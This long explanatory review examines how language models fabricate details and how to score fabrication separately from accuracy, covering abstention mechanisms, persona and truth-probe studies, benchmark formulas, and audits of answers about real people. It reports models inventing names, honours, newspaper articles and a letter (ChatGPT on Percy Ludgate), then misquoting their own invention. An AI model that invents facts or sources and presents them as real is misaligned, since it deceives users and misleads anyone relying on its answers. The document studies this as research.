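A *Δ* of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. *Δ* separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with a randomly chosen answerable question scoring higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the information needed to decline was often present inside the model but was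 outweighed.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in the earlier layers push towards an answer, and components in later layers push back, often too weakly. Making the later ones up to a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers. Anthropic found nearly the reverse order, in which declining comes first and a familiar name overrides it. Both accounts could be right, because the models and the questions differ. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the needed information, rather than questions about obscure people.

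*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's familiarity with an entity comes in degrees, at least in the Polish model Bielik. In its experiments, suppressing abstention was as easy as inducing it.

### The same invented names

*The Ghost Couple*, a preprint by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), suggests that when a model supplies a detail it never learned, habit plays a large part in determining which one. They gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models 30 prompts that each asked for one fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or a historian of ancient Rome. Claude Sonnet 4 named the expert Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93%. The GPT models' most common name, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23%.

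Brzozowski and Chung also asked models for pairs of experts. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and they argue that models produce fixed couples and trios far more often than chance. The Sonnet 4 figures support this only weakly. Vasquez appeared in 60% of those answers and Chen in 30%, so the two names would have appeared together in about 18% even if the model had picked each independently. The Claude Opus 4 figures are better evidence, since the pair appeared in 20% of its answers against an expected 10%. All these percentages are rough, because each comes from 30 prompts.

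The tendency is weaker in later versions. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about single experts and 10% of Opus 4.7's. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that the developer deliberately suppressed the tendency, although a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

The prompts asked for fictional people, so it was appropriate for the models to invent them. The fabrication came later, when somebody presented such people as real. On Zenodo, a research repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to two nonexistent journals. The papers were dated from 2020 to 2023, but almost all were uploaded in March and April 2026. Although the researchers searched by journal rather than by author, the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

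Sarah Chen, the name of one of the nonexistent EFF experts, is also among the recurring names, and one Claude model used it in 13% of its answers about single experts. This suggests that a model may have written those articles, but it doesn't prove it, because Sarah Chen is an ordinary name.

*The Ghost Couple* shows that models have habits when they write fiction. The same habits probably supply missing details in answers about history, though this is an inference. A model that has learned nothing about whom Gladstone dined with on a given evening will probably name a bishop or a cabinet colleague, because such men were typical guests. Habits like these can make guesses harder to detect by asking the same question several times. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed that it was guessing, but if a model guesses Aris Thorne 93% of the time, the name would look like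 a fact it had learned.

### Whether a persona makes invention more likely

There are reasons to expect a model to invent more details when it plays a historical figure. A historian asked about Gladstone's dinner companions in May 1850 can reply that no record survives. Gladstone would be unlikely to say that about his own dinner, so a model playing him has fewer natural ways to decline. The assistant role may also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport when a user asked, but it completed the bare phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Playing Gladstone may also move a model somewhat away from the assistant role in which it learned to decline, but this is a guess that needs to be tested by experiment.

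Most persona experiments have tested whether telling a model that it is an expert makes it more accurate. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites several that found small and unpredictable effects on benchmark scores, including *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues. It also describes PRISM, a 2026 study in which expert personas helped with some kinds of task but made models worse at retrieving knowledge. That loss is relevant to factual accuracy but is weaker evidence about fabrication, because benchmark scores do not distinguish distorted facts from invented ones, and multiple-choice tests give a model no opportunity to invent an event such as a meeting.

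Ji and colleagues' own experiment comes closer. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. Eight models answered both versions, and a simulated user then continued each conversation until it was three to five turns long. A model judge checked whether the answers introduced citations, statistics, names or quotations without support. It did not look anything up, so a true but unsupported statistic would count against a model.

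According to the paper's abstract, personas increase such unsupported detail, but the judge's scores show a very small effect. Six of the eight models did worse with a persona, one was almost unchanged and GPT-5.4 did slightly better. The largest fall was 2.5 percentage points and the average was about 0.9. Scores for following explicit instructions, such as a word limit, fell much more, by 17 to 30 points. But seven of the eight models scored higher with a persona for correct statements about the subject.

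Asking a model to write a guideline as a cardiologist is also very different from asking it to recall Beethoven's mother as Beethoven. Ji and colleagues removed requests that depended on the role, which was sensible for a fair comparison but excluded the questions people most want to ask a historical persona. In none of these experiments did researchers ask a model the same questions about a documented life in and out of character and check each answer against the records. The claim that a persona raises the fabrication rate for such questions is therefore still an inference.

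Fine-tuning may bring a separate risk. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zorik Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Shao and colleagues trained their Beethoven model on invented scenes that contained a great deal of new information.

### What role-play changes inside a model

A model playing a character could state a falsehood because its internal record of the facts has changed, or because it is producing what the character would say. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they prepared 120 claims that are now known to be false but that the person would have accepted,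 such as, for Darwin, that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

The researchers measured the effect of each persona with a truth probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They fitted it to 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, the score for the aether should rise towards 1.

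The researchers created the personas in four ways. The lightest was a written instruction, followed by a list of up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. The most thorough was Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they included models with "emergent misalignment", meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad material, here mainly harmful medical advice, had made them behave badly across many subjects.

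In a second test, the researchers wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded how often the model stuck to the claim, and separately whether it reasoned from the claim when a later question depended on it. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested the misaligned model on different claims, many about historical atrocities, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others.

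| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models took on their roles, identifying themselves as the character 98% of the time, but their truth scores for the period's false beliefs barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues found that instructions and sample answers also had little effect on these scores. Open Character Training did raise the scores for the character's false beliefs, and it made the model more likely to deny modern facts that the character's contemporaries would have rejected.

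Sturgeon and colleagues published an exchange in which the lighter kind of role-play gives way. Their fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it replied, still in Darwin's manner, that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Klein's Obama bot also backed down, but it only replaced one false claim about Arne Duncan with another, so backing down under questioning doesn't necessarily bring a persona closer to the truth.

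The probe results are good evidence that ordinary role-play can change a model's answers about well-known matters without much changing how it represents them, but they don't extend easily to invented details. Training text contains plenty of material on whether the aether exists, so the model has a modern answer for the persona to contradict. That text may contain nothing about a dinner in May 1850. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and a good invention is coherent and likely. A high score for a statement about the dinner would not show that the dinner took place or that the model had any information about it, and a low score might mean only that the sentence was unusual.

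The researchers also wrote the claims in advance, so the experiment did not measure how often a persona makes something up unprompted. A probe might be more useful for inventions that contradict a well-documented fact, such as the Beethoven model's claim that his mother worked in Vienna. If a model made such a claim while its probe score was low, that would suggest the role had overridden something the model had learned. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test such claims.

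## How to score fabrication separately from accuracy

Scoring fabrication is much like ordinary fact-checking, except that the checker also has to sort the errors.

### From sources to verdicts

The checker fixes the evidence set before reading any answers. Someone who looks for sources afterwards will search harder for some claims than for others, and may accept a web page that repeats something the model invented. For questions about Gladstone's time in Parliament, the evidence set could consist of election returns, a list of ministers, the reports of debates and his published diaries.

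The choice of sources matters even for simple facts. In 1880 Gladstone won both Leeds and Midlothian and chose to sit for Midlothian. A list of the seats he sat for leaves out Leeds, so a checker using only that list would wrongly mark "he was elected for Leeds in 1880" as invented.

Next, the checker splits each answer into checkable claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "he won it again in 1835" becomes "Gladstone won Newark again in 1835". The checker leaves out opinions and pleasantries and counts a repeated claim once. The checker needs a written rule for how finely to split, because the rule affects the scores. For example, "He sat for Newark from 1832" could be one claim or two (that he sat for Newark, and that he started in 1832).

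Two people then independently label each claim as supported, distorted, invented or undecided, without knowing which model wrote the answer. A third person settles disagreements. Cases where the model declined to answer are counted separately as abstentions.

### The formulas

Let *S*, *D*, *I* and *U* be the numbers of supported, distorted, invented and undecided claims. The total number of checkable claims is

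*N* = *S* + *D* + *I* + *U*

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | *S*/*N* |
| Fabrication rate | *I*/*N* |
| Upper bound on the fabrication rate | (*I* + *U*)/*N* |
| Share of answers with an invention | answers with at least one invented detail / all answers |

The upper bound counts every undecided claim as invented. If the other verdicts are right, the true share of invented claims lies between *I*/*N* and (*I* + *U*)/*N*. A wide gap between the two means the records are too patchy to estimate that share precisely.

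The share of answers with at least one invention is closer to what a user experiences than the fabrication rate, and it can be far higher. If 2% of claims are inventions, scattered at random, and each answer contains 20 claims, about 33% of answers (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain an invention. In practice, inventions tend to cluster, since an invented meeting usually comes with an invented conversation, so the share would probably be lower.

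Abstentions contribute no claims, so they don't affect *S*/*N* or *I*/*N*. A model that declined 90 of 100 questions and answered the other 10 perfectly would have an accuracy of 100% and a fabrication rate of zero. The checker therefore also has to report how often the model declined and how many supported claims it gave per question.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, with 24% right against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while the newer model declined 52% of the questions and answered 26% incorrectly.

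### Three answers about Gladstone

In this invented example, three chatbots play Gladstone, and a user asks each about his career in Parliament. No model wrote the answers, but the facts about Gladstone are real.

Answers A and B share eight supported claims. Five are that he sat for Newark from 1832, Oxford University from 1847, South Lancashire from 1865, Greenwich from 1868 and Midlothian from 1880. The other three are that he first became Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1852, first became prime minister in 1868 and last resigned as prime minister in 1894.

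Answer A adds that he presented his first Budget in 1855 and his first Irish Home Rule Bill in 1884. Both events happened, but in 1853 and 1886.

Answer B adds that Gladstone sat for Bristol in 1846 and that he asked the playwright Richard Brinsley Sheridan for advice on his 1853 Budget speech. Gladstone had no seat between giving up Newark and winning Oxford University, so the invented Bristol seat fills a real gap in his career. Sheridan died in 1816, when Gladstone was six.

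Answer C gives only Newark, Oxford University and the two dates as prime minister, in flat modern prose such as "I was an MP from 1832 and got the top job in 1868." Raters who judge only how well each answer suits Gladstone give A four points out of five, B five and C one.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Supported | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Distorted | 2 | 0 | 0 |
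| Invented | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual accuracy | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Fabrication rate | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Persona rating | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A and B are equally accurate, but only B invents anything. A and C invent nothing, but their persona ratings as Gladstone differ by three points. C has perfect accuracy but gives the user half as many true facts as either of the others. B has the best persona rating and the worst fabrication rate. Real systems might not show this pattern, but none of the three scores can substitute for another.

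The same data give several correct summary figures, so a study has to state which one it uses. Two of the 24 claims are inventions, or 8.3%. The average of the three answers' fabrication rates is lower, at 6.7%, because it gives C's four claims as much weight as the ten in A or B. One answer in three contains an invention.

Splitting the claims more finely would also change the result. If each date counted as a separate claim, A would have 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and its accuracy would rise to 90%. B's accuracy would stay at 80%, because the dates in its two invented claims are also invented.

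Suppose B also made an undecided claim, that a stranger on a train had praised the Budget. B's fabrication rate would fall from 20% to 18% (2 of 11), although the answer would be no more truthful. The upper bound would rise from 20% to 27% (3 of 11), so a study should report both figures.

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues made claim-by-claim checking popular with *FActScore* (2023). They asked language models for short biographies, split each biography into single-fact statements, and had people check every statement against Wikipedia. The score was the share of statements that Wikipedia supported, and ChatGPT scored 58%. A true statement missing from Wikipedia lowered the model's score.

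Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. In their system, SAFE, a language model splits an answer into statements and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It discards irrelevant statements, runs several searches for each of the rest and decides whether the results support that statement.

They also corrected for short answers. A share of supported statements, which they call precision, rewards a model for saying very little. They therefore combined it with a measure of how many supported statements the answer gives, up to a number *K* that a reader might want:

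*P* = *S* / (supported + unsupported statements)

*R* = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

With *K* set at 8, Gladstone answers A and B both score 0.89 and C scores 0.67. The correction penalises C for being short, but A and B still tie because SAFE counts both a misdated Budget and an invented adviser as unsupported.

Later work fixed other faults. Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VeriScore* (2024) extracts only claims that a source could verify, so it doesn't count advice or opinions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Core* (2024) that a model can raise its score with obvious or repetitive statements, and proposed selecting distinct, informative claims.

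*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) deals with people who share a name. A biography can pass FActScore if every statement is true of somebody with that name, even if no single person did all those things. Answer B could cause a similar mistake. The playwright's grandson, also called Richard Brinsley Sheridan, was an MP in 1853, so a hasty search would find a Sheridan whom Gladstone could well have consulted.

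These corrections make the count of supported claims more trustworthy, but they don't separate distorted facts from invented ones. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) comes closer, with human labels for 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions. One label, "partial hallucination", is for answers that address the main question but add made-up facts. A test that compares only the main answer with an answer key would mark these answers correct.

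### When accuracy and errors rise together

A model can become more accurate and less reliable at the same time. OpenAI's internal test PersonQA consists of questions about people and publicly available facts. In April 2025, OpenAI released the models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, the technical and safety report that accompanies a new model (OpenAI, 2025). The first two columns below show OpenAI's PersonQA figures for these models and the earlier o1. The last column is 100% minus the first two.

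| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The model presumably didn't answer the remaining questions. If so, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show why o3 answered more often, and the company said it needed more research to understand the cause.

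The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted whether the result justified dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating more. Without the questions and answers, outsiders can't tell whether o3's errors were mostly wrong dates or invented events. PersonQA shows that accuracy and errors can rise together, but it doesn't provide a fabrication rate.

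### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a test that subtracts points for wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, software and the humanities, and each calls for a short exact answer. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

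Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the four totals, the measures are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly but had the best index score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have scored zero on the index and come fourth out of 36, so reports should show the index beside accuracy.

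The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 30. Its wrong answers make up 10% of all questions, 14% of the questions it attempted and 25% of those it didn't get right, which is the figure AA-Omniscience would report.

Other tests use other denominators, so "hallucination rates" from different tests may not measure the same thing. *KGHaluBench* has one rate that excludes abstentions, like the 14% here, and another that divides the number of incorrect facts by the highest score the model could have reached.

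The denominator can also exaggerate a change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right shows that Fable 5 gave wrong answers to about 22.0% of all questions and Fable 5.1 to about 23.8%. The newer model thus gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, and its index was level with the older model's.

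Anthropic described a similar change in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same month. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

Artificial Analysis revised its AA-Omniscience test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't comparable with older ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is still more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

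Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, is next at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions it can't answer correctly, so this result doesn't make LFM3-1.7B a better source of information than Fable 5.2.

These figures are the best available evidence on how often current models guess wrongly from memory, but they aren't fabrication rates. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A model that answers 28.0 has given a wrong value for a real quantity, which is a distortion rather than a fabrication. The short answers also leave little room for extra details such as an imaginary meeting, and the test doesn't ask models to play anyone.

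OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses longer answers from more natural conversations. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and had newer models answer again. It measured how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. Because earlier models had made errors in these conversations, OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in everyday use. Like AA-Omniscience, the test doesn't separate fabrications from other errors.

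### Reporting uncertainty

A fabrication rate comes from a sample of questions, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. Readers need to know how much it could differ, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the company's announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate reported for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

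OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model and the details of the run. That matters little for a score of 80%, but the noise can be as large as a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items in the company's internal hallucination benchmark.

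The number of answers in a test strongly affects how well it can distinguish two error rates. With 500 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.8% to 6.3% for an error rate of 4.2% and 1.1% to 3.6% for a rate of 2%, so the two intervals overlap. With 5,000 answers, the intervals would be 3.7% to 4.8% and 1.6% to 2.4%, and chance in the choice of questions would be a poor explanation for the difference.

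Claims within one answer aren't independent, because one invention often leads to another. Treating them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of claims:

effective *N* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. Suppose a checker has 100 answers of 20 claims each, a fabrication rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.1. The 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 690 independent ones, so the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points rather than 1.0. Adding answers would reduce the margin more than lengthening them. If many questions concern the same person, the checker should group the claims by person, since a model that has little information about someone will probably invent details in several answers.

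A checker who finds no inventions in *n* independent answers still can't report that the true rate is zero. The 95% upper limit on the share of answers with an invention is roughly 3/*n*, or about 3% for 100 answers.

Repeating a test addresses only part of this uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues ran theirs ten times on several models and the scores hardly changed, so randomness in the models' replies matters little over 6,000 questions. But repeating the same test can't tell us how much the scores would change with different questions, or how often the grading model was wrong.

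### Severity weights

The fabrication rate counts an invented breakfast guest and an invented rape accusation equally. One remedy is to give each invention a weight *w* for the harm it could do and divide the total weight by the number of claims:

weighted fabrication score = (sum of *w* over all invented details) / *N*

Suppose two chatbots each make 100 claims. The first invents five breakfast guests, and the second invents one criminal conviction. If a guest has a weight of 1 and a conviction has a weight of 10, the second chatbot is worse, with a score of 0.10 per claim against 0.05. If a conviction has a weight of only 4, the first is worse. No experiment can determine the right weights, because they express a judgement about harm. A study that uses weights should choose them before scoring and publish the number of inventions at each level of harm, so that readers can apply their own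 weights.

A simpler method is to count serious errors separately. In 2025 OpenAI published such figures for its models' answers on real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
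| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of incorrect claims was about a quarter lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, but the share of responses with a major error was almost half as large. The errors may have become less serious, or the major ones may have been concentrated in fewer responses. The number of correct claims per response also fell from 6.8 to 5.9, so part of the improvement may have come from saying less. By contrast, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors and more correct claims than GPT-4o.

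Newer models have replaced these, and "incorrect" covers distortions as well as inventions. The format is still good because it shows the error rate, the serious errors and the amount of correct information side by side.

### Agreement between raters

Two careful raters won't always agree on whether a claim is invented. When inventions are rare, their simple percentage agreement can be high even if they often disagree about which claims are invented. Suppose two raters check the same 200 claims and each marks ten as invented, but only five of those are the same claims. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, but each disagrees with half of the other's "invented" verdicts.

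A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each rater had given the same number of each verdict but assigned them to items at random. In the example *pₑ* is 0.905, so *κ* is about 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

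A study should also report which verdicts the raters confuse. If they disagree over whether a claim is "distorted" or "invented", the rule for separating the two usually needs work. If they disagree over "invented" and "undecided", they probably have different ideas of how complete the records are. Raters can also disagree earlier, when they split the answer into claims, and a study will miss this if it compares only their verdicts on a shared list of claims.

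### Errors of model judges

Large tests rely on model judges, because people are too slow and expensive to check every claim. Wei and colleagues estimated that SAFE costs about a twentieth as much as human raters. It agreed with those raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 statements. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

OpenAI used a judge with web access to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the judge and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested the judge caught more real errors than the checkers did. Low agreement with humans therefore doesn't prove a judge is bad, since the checkers may have searched less thoroughly. But in both cases the developers of the system settled the disagreements, so an outside check would be more convincing.

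When inventions are rare, a judge's false alarms can distort the measured fabrication rate much more than the inventions it misses. Suppose a model's true fabrication rate is 4%, and the judge catches 80% of inventions but also flags 5% of all other claims. In 1,000 claims, the judge catches 32 of the 40 inventions and wrongly flags 48 other claims. The reported rate is 8%, twice the true rate, and most of the flagged claims are false alarms.

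A checker who knows how often the judge makes each mistake can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of inventions that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other claims that it correctly does not flag. In the example, (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.04, the true rate. The correction works only if people have measured the judge's mistakes on similar answers. A judge that does well on modern encyclopedia facts may do worse on Victorian politics or on claims made in a confident first-person voice.

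Popular misquotations can mislead a judge model as easily as they mislead a hurried human checker, particularly if the judge learned them from the same web pages as the model it is grading. A fixed evidence set helps if the judge must cite the passage supporting each claim and a person can look it up. The judge also needs an "undecided" option, because otherwise it has to guess about private conversations, much as the graded models do.

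People can then check by hand every claim the judge flags. In the example, checking the 80 flagged claims would remove the 48 false alarms, but the eight missed inventions would still be among the other 920 claims. A random sample of 100 of those would probably contain at most one invention, so measuring how much a judge misses takes far more human checking than measuring how often it raises a false alarm.

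## Audits of model answers against one documented life

A checker can settle many more claims about a person when somebody already knows that person's life in detail. Three audits have relied on such knowledge. In one, researchers questioned ChatGPT about an inventor they had studied closely. In the other two, the auditors checked answers about themselves. The results range from no errors to a failure rate of 96.7%, largely because the auditors asked for different kinds of text and counted different things.

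### Percy Ludgate and the share of fake words

Percy Ludgate (1883–1922) was an Irish accountant who published a design for a mechanical computer in 1909. Few records of his life survive, but Brian Coghlan and Brian Randell had published several studies of them before they wrote *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate* (2023) with O'Boyle. In that paper, they printed ChatGPT's answers to twelve prompts about Ludgate and highlighted the parts they judged false.

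Ludgate never went to university, but ChatGPT said that he had studied engineering at University College Cork and become a civil engineer. When the researchers asked for evidence of the engineering career, ChatGPT cited an article in *The Irish Times* of 14 October 1922 and a letter that Ludgate had supposedly written to the paper in 1915. On request, it supplied page numbers and the full text of both. The researchers looked up the issues and found neither the article nor the letter. The contents of a newspaper issue are fixed and can be checked in full, so both texts are clearly inventions.

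When the researchers later told ChatGPT that Ludgate had worked as an accountant, it agreed and quoted the letter as mentioning his "practical experience in accountancy". Those words did not appear in the text of the letter it had supplied four answers earlier.

Two of the prompts asked ChatGPT to speak as Ludgate. In character, it said that Charles Babbage, the Victorian computing pioneer, had inspired Ludgate's machine, but Ludgate wrote in 1909 that he had not known of Babbage's work until he had finished his first design. ChatGPT had already made the same mistake out of character, so the persona probably didn't cause it.

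Coghlan and colleagues left a few claims open, such as ChatGPT's statement that the *Cork Examiner* of 6 June 1907 reported Ludgate's election to a literary society, because they had not yet examined that issue of the newspaper. But they called other statements "completely fictional" because there was no evidence for them, and a lack of evidence is a weaker reason when so few records survive.

Randell, Coghlan and O'Boyle (2024) counted 1,007 of ChatGPT's 2,086 words as fake, or 48%. In *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate*, a 2023 message to a mailing list, Randell had described the result as "48% fake facts", but the figure is a share of words. The invented letter adds 165 words to the fake total, while a wrong year adds only one. The letter and the article together contain about 300 words, nearly 30% of the fake total. Without them, the share would have been about 40%.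 The count also depends on how much of a false sentence the checker marks. If "he died in 1924" is false, the checker could mark one word or all four.

The often-repeated fall from 48% to 7% comes from a later test. Ubiquity, an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published an edited version of the full report with Walter Tichy as a fourth author. According to *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications About Percy Ludgate*, a summary of that paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, Tichy put the same questions to Claude 3 in July 2024, and 7% of the 3,107 words in its answers were fabrications. The summary warrants some caution because it dates the first experiment to late 2022, although the transcripts are from April 2023, and in one place it calls the fall a "41% reduction". The fall is 41 percentage points, or about 85%.

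Claude 3 probably invented much less, but the percentage of invented words may exaggerate the improvement. According to OwnYourAI, Claude 3 answered that it had no access to specific newspaper articles, and ChatGPT's longest inventions were newspaper texts. Claude 3's answers were also 50% longer than ChatGPT's, and every additional word that isn't invented lowers the percentage, including words in apologies and disclaimers.

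Ludgate had also become better documented by then. The 2023 report had put ChatGPT's errors online next to the corrections, where a newer model could learn from them. Randell (2025) found that the AI search service Perplexity gave much better informed answers about Ludgate than ChatGPT had, and thought later web material was part of the reason. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 are long out of date, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

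### MonperrusBench

For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, sent many more models a single prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and checked the answers himself. As the subject, he could settle claims that an outside checker could not. For example, Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, and he knew that it wasn't one.

The paper's abstract mentions 29 models, but its full results list 33. Monperrus found no errors in the answers from thirteen of them, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro Preview four and Grok 4 nine. The open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

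These totals combine distorted facts with invented ones. The distortions include wrong dates. Two models gave Monperrus's birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and several dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Other models credited him with real software that other people had written, which is closer to a misattributed quotation. The clear inventions include honours and research groups he never belonged to, such as a "Software Improvement Technology research group". Three models listed European Research Council funding among his honours, and Grok 4 also listed best-paper awards.

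Monperrus counted the errors in each biography but not the claims, which favours short answers. GPT-5 nano made no errors and wrote the shortest biography, while gpt-oss-20b made the most errors and wrote one about eight times as long. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure called Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts that answer as correct, although it contains no biography.

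Each model also gave only one answer. Monperrus turned randomness down as far as the software allowed, which makes an answer easier to reproduce but doesn't show how the model would answer a differently worded request. GPT-5.1 made two errors and GPT-5.2 made none, but that difference is too small to establish that the newer model is better.

Monperrus also tested whether language models could do the checking. He gave five judges each biography and a list of the false statements he had found across all the models, and asked which of those statements appeared in the biography.

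| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Precision is the share of a judge's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of actual errors that it found. F1 combines the two as Wei and colleagues' F1@*K* does, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious error. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found seven of every eight errors and raised almost no false alarms.

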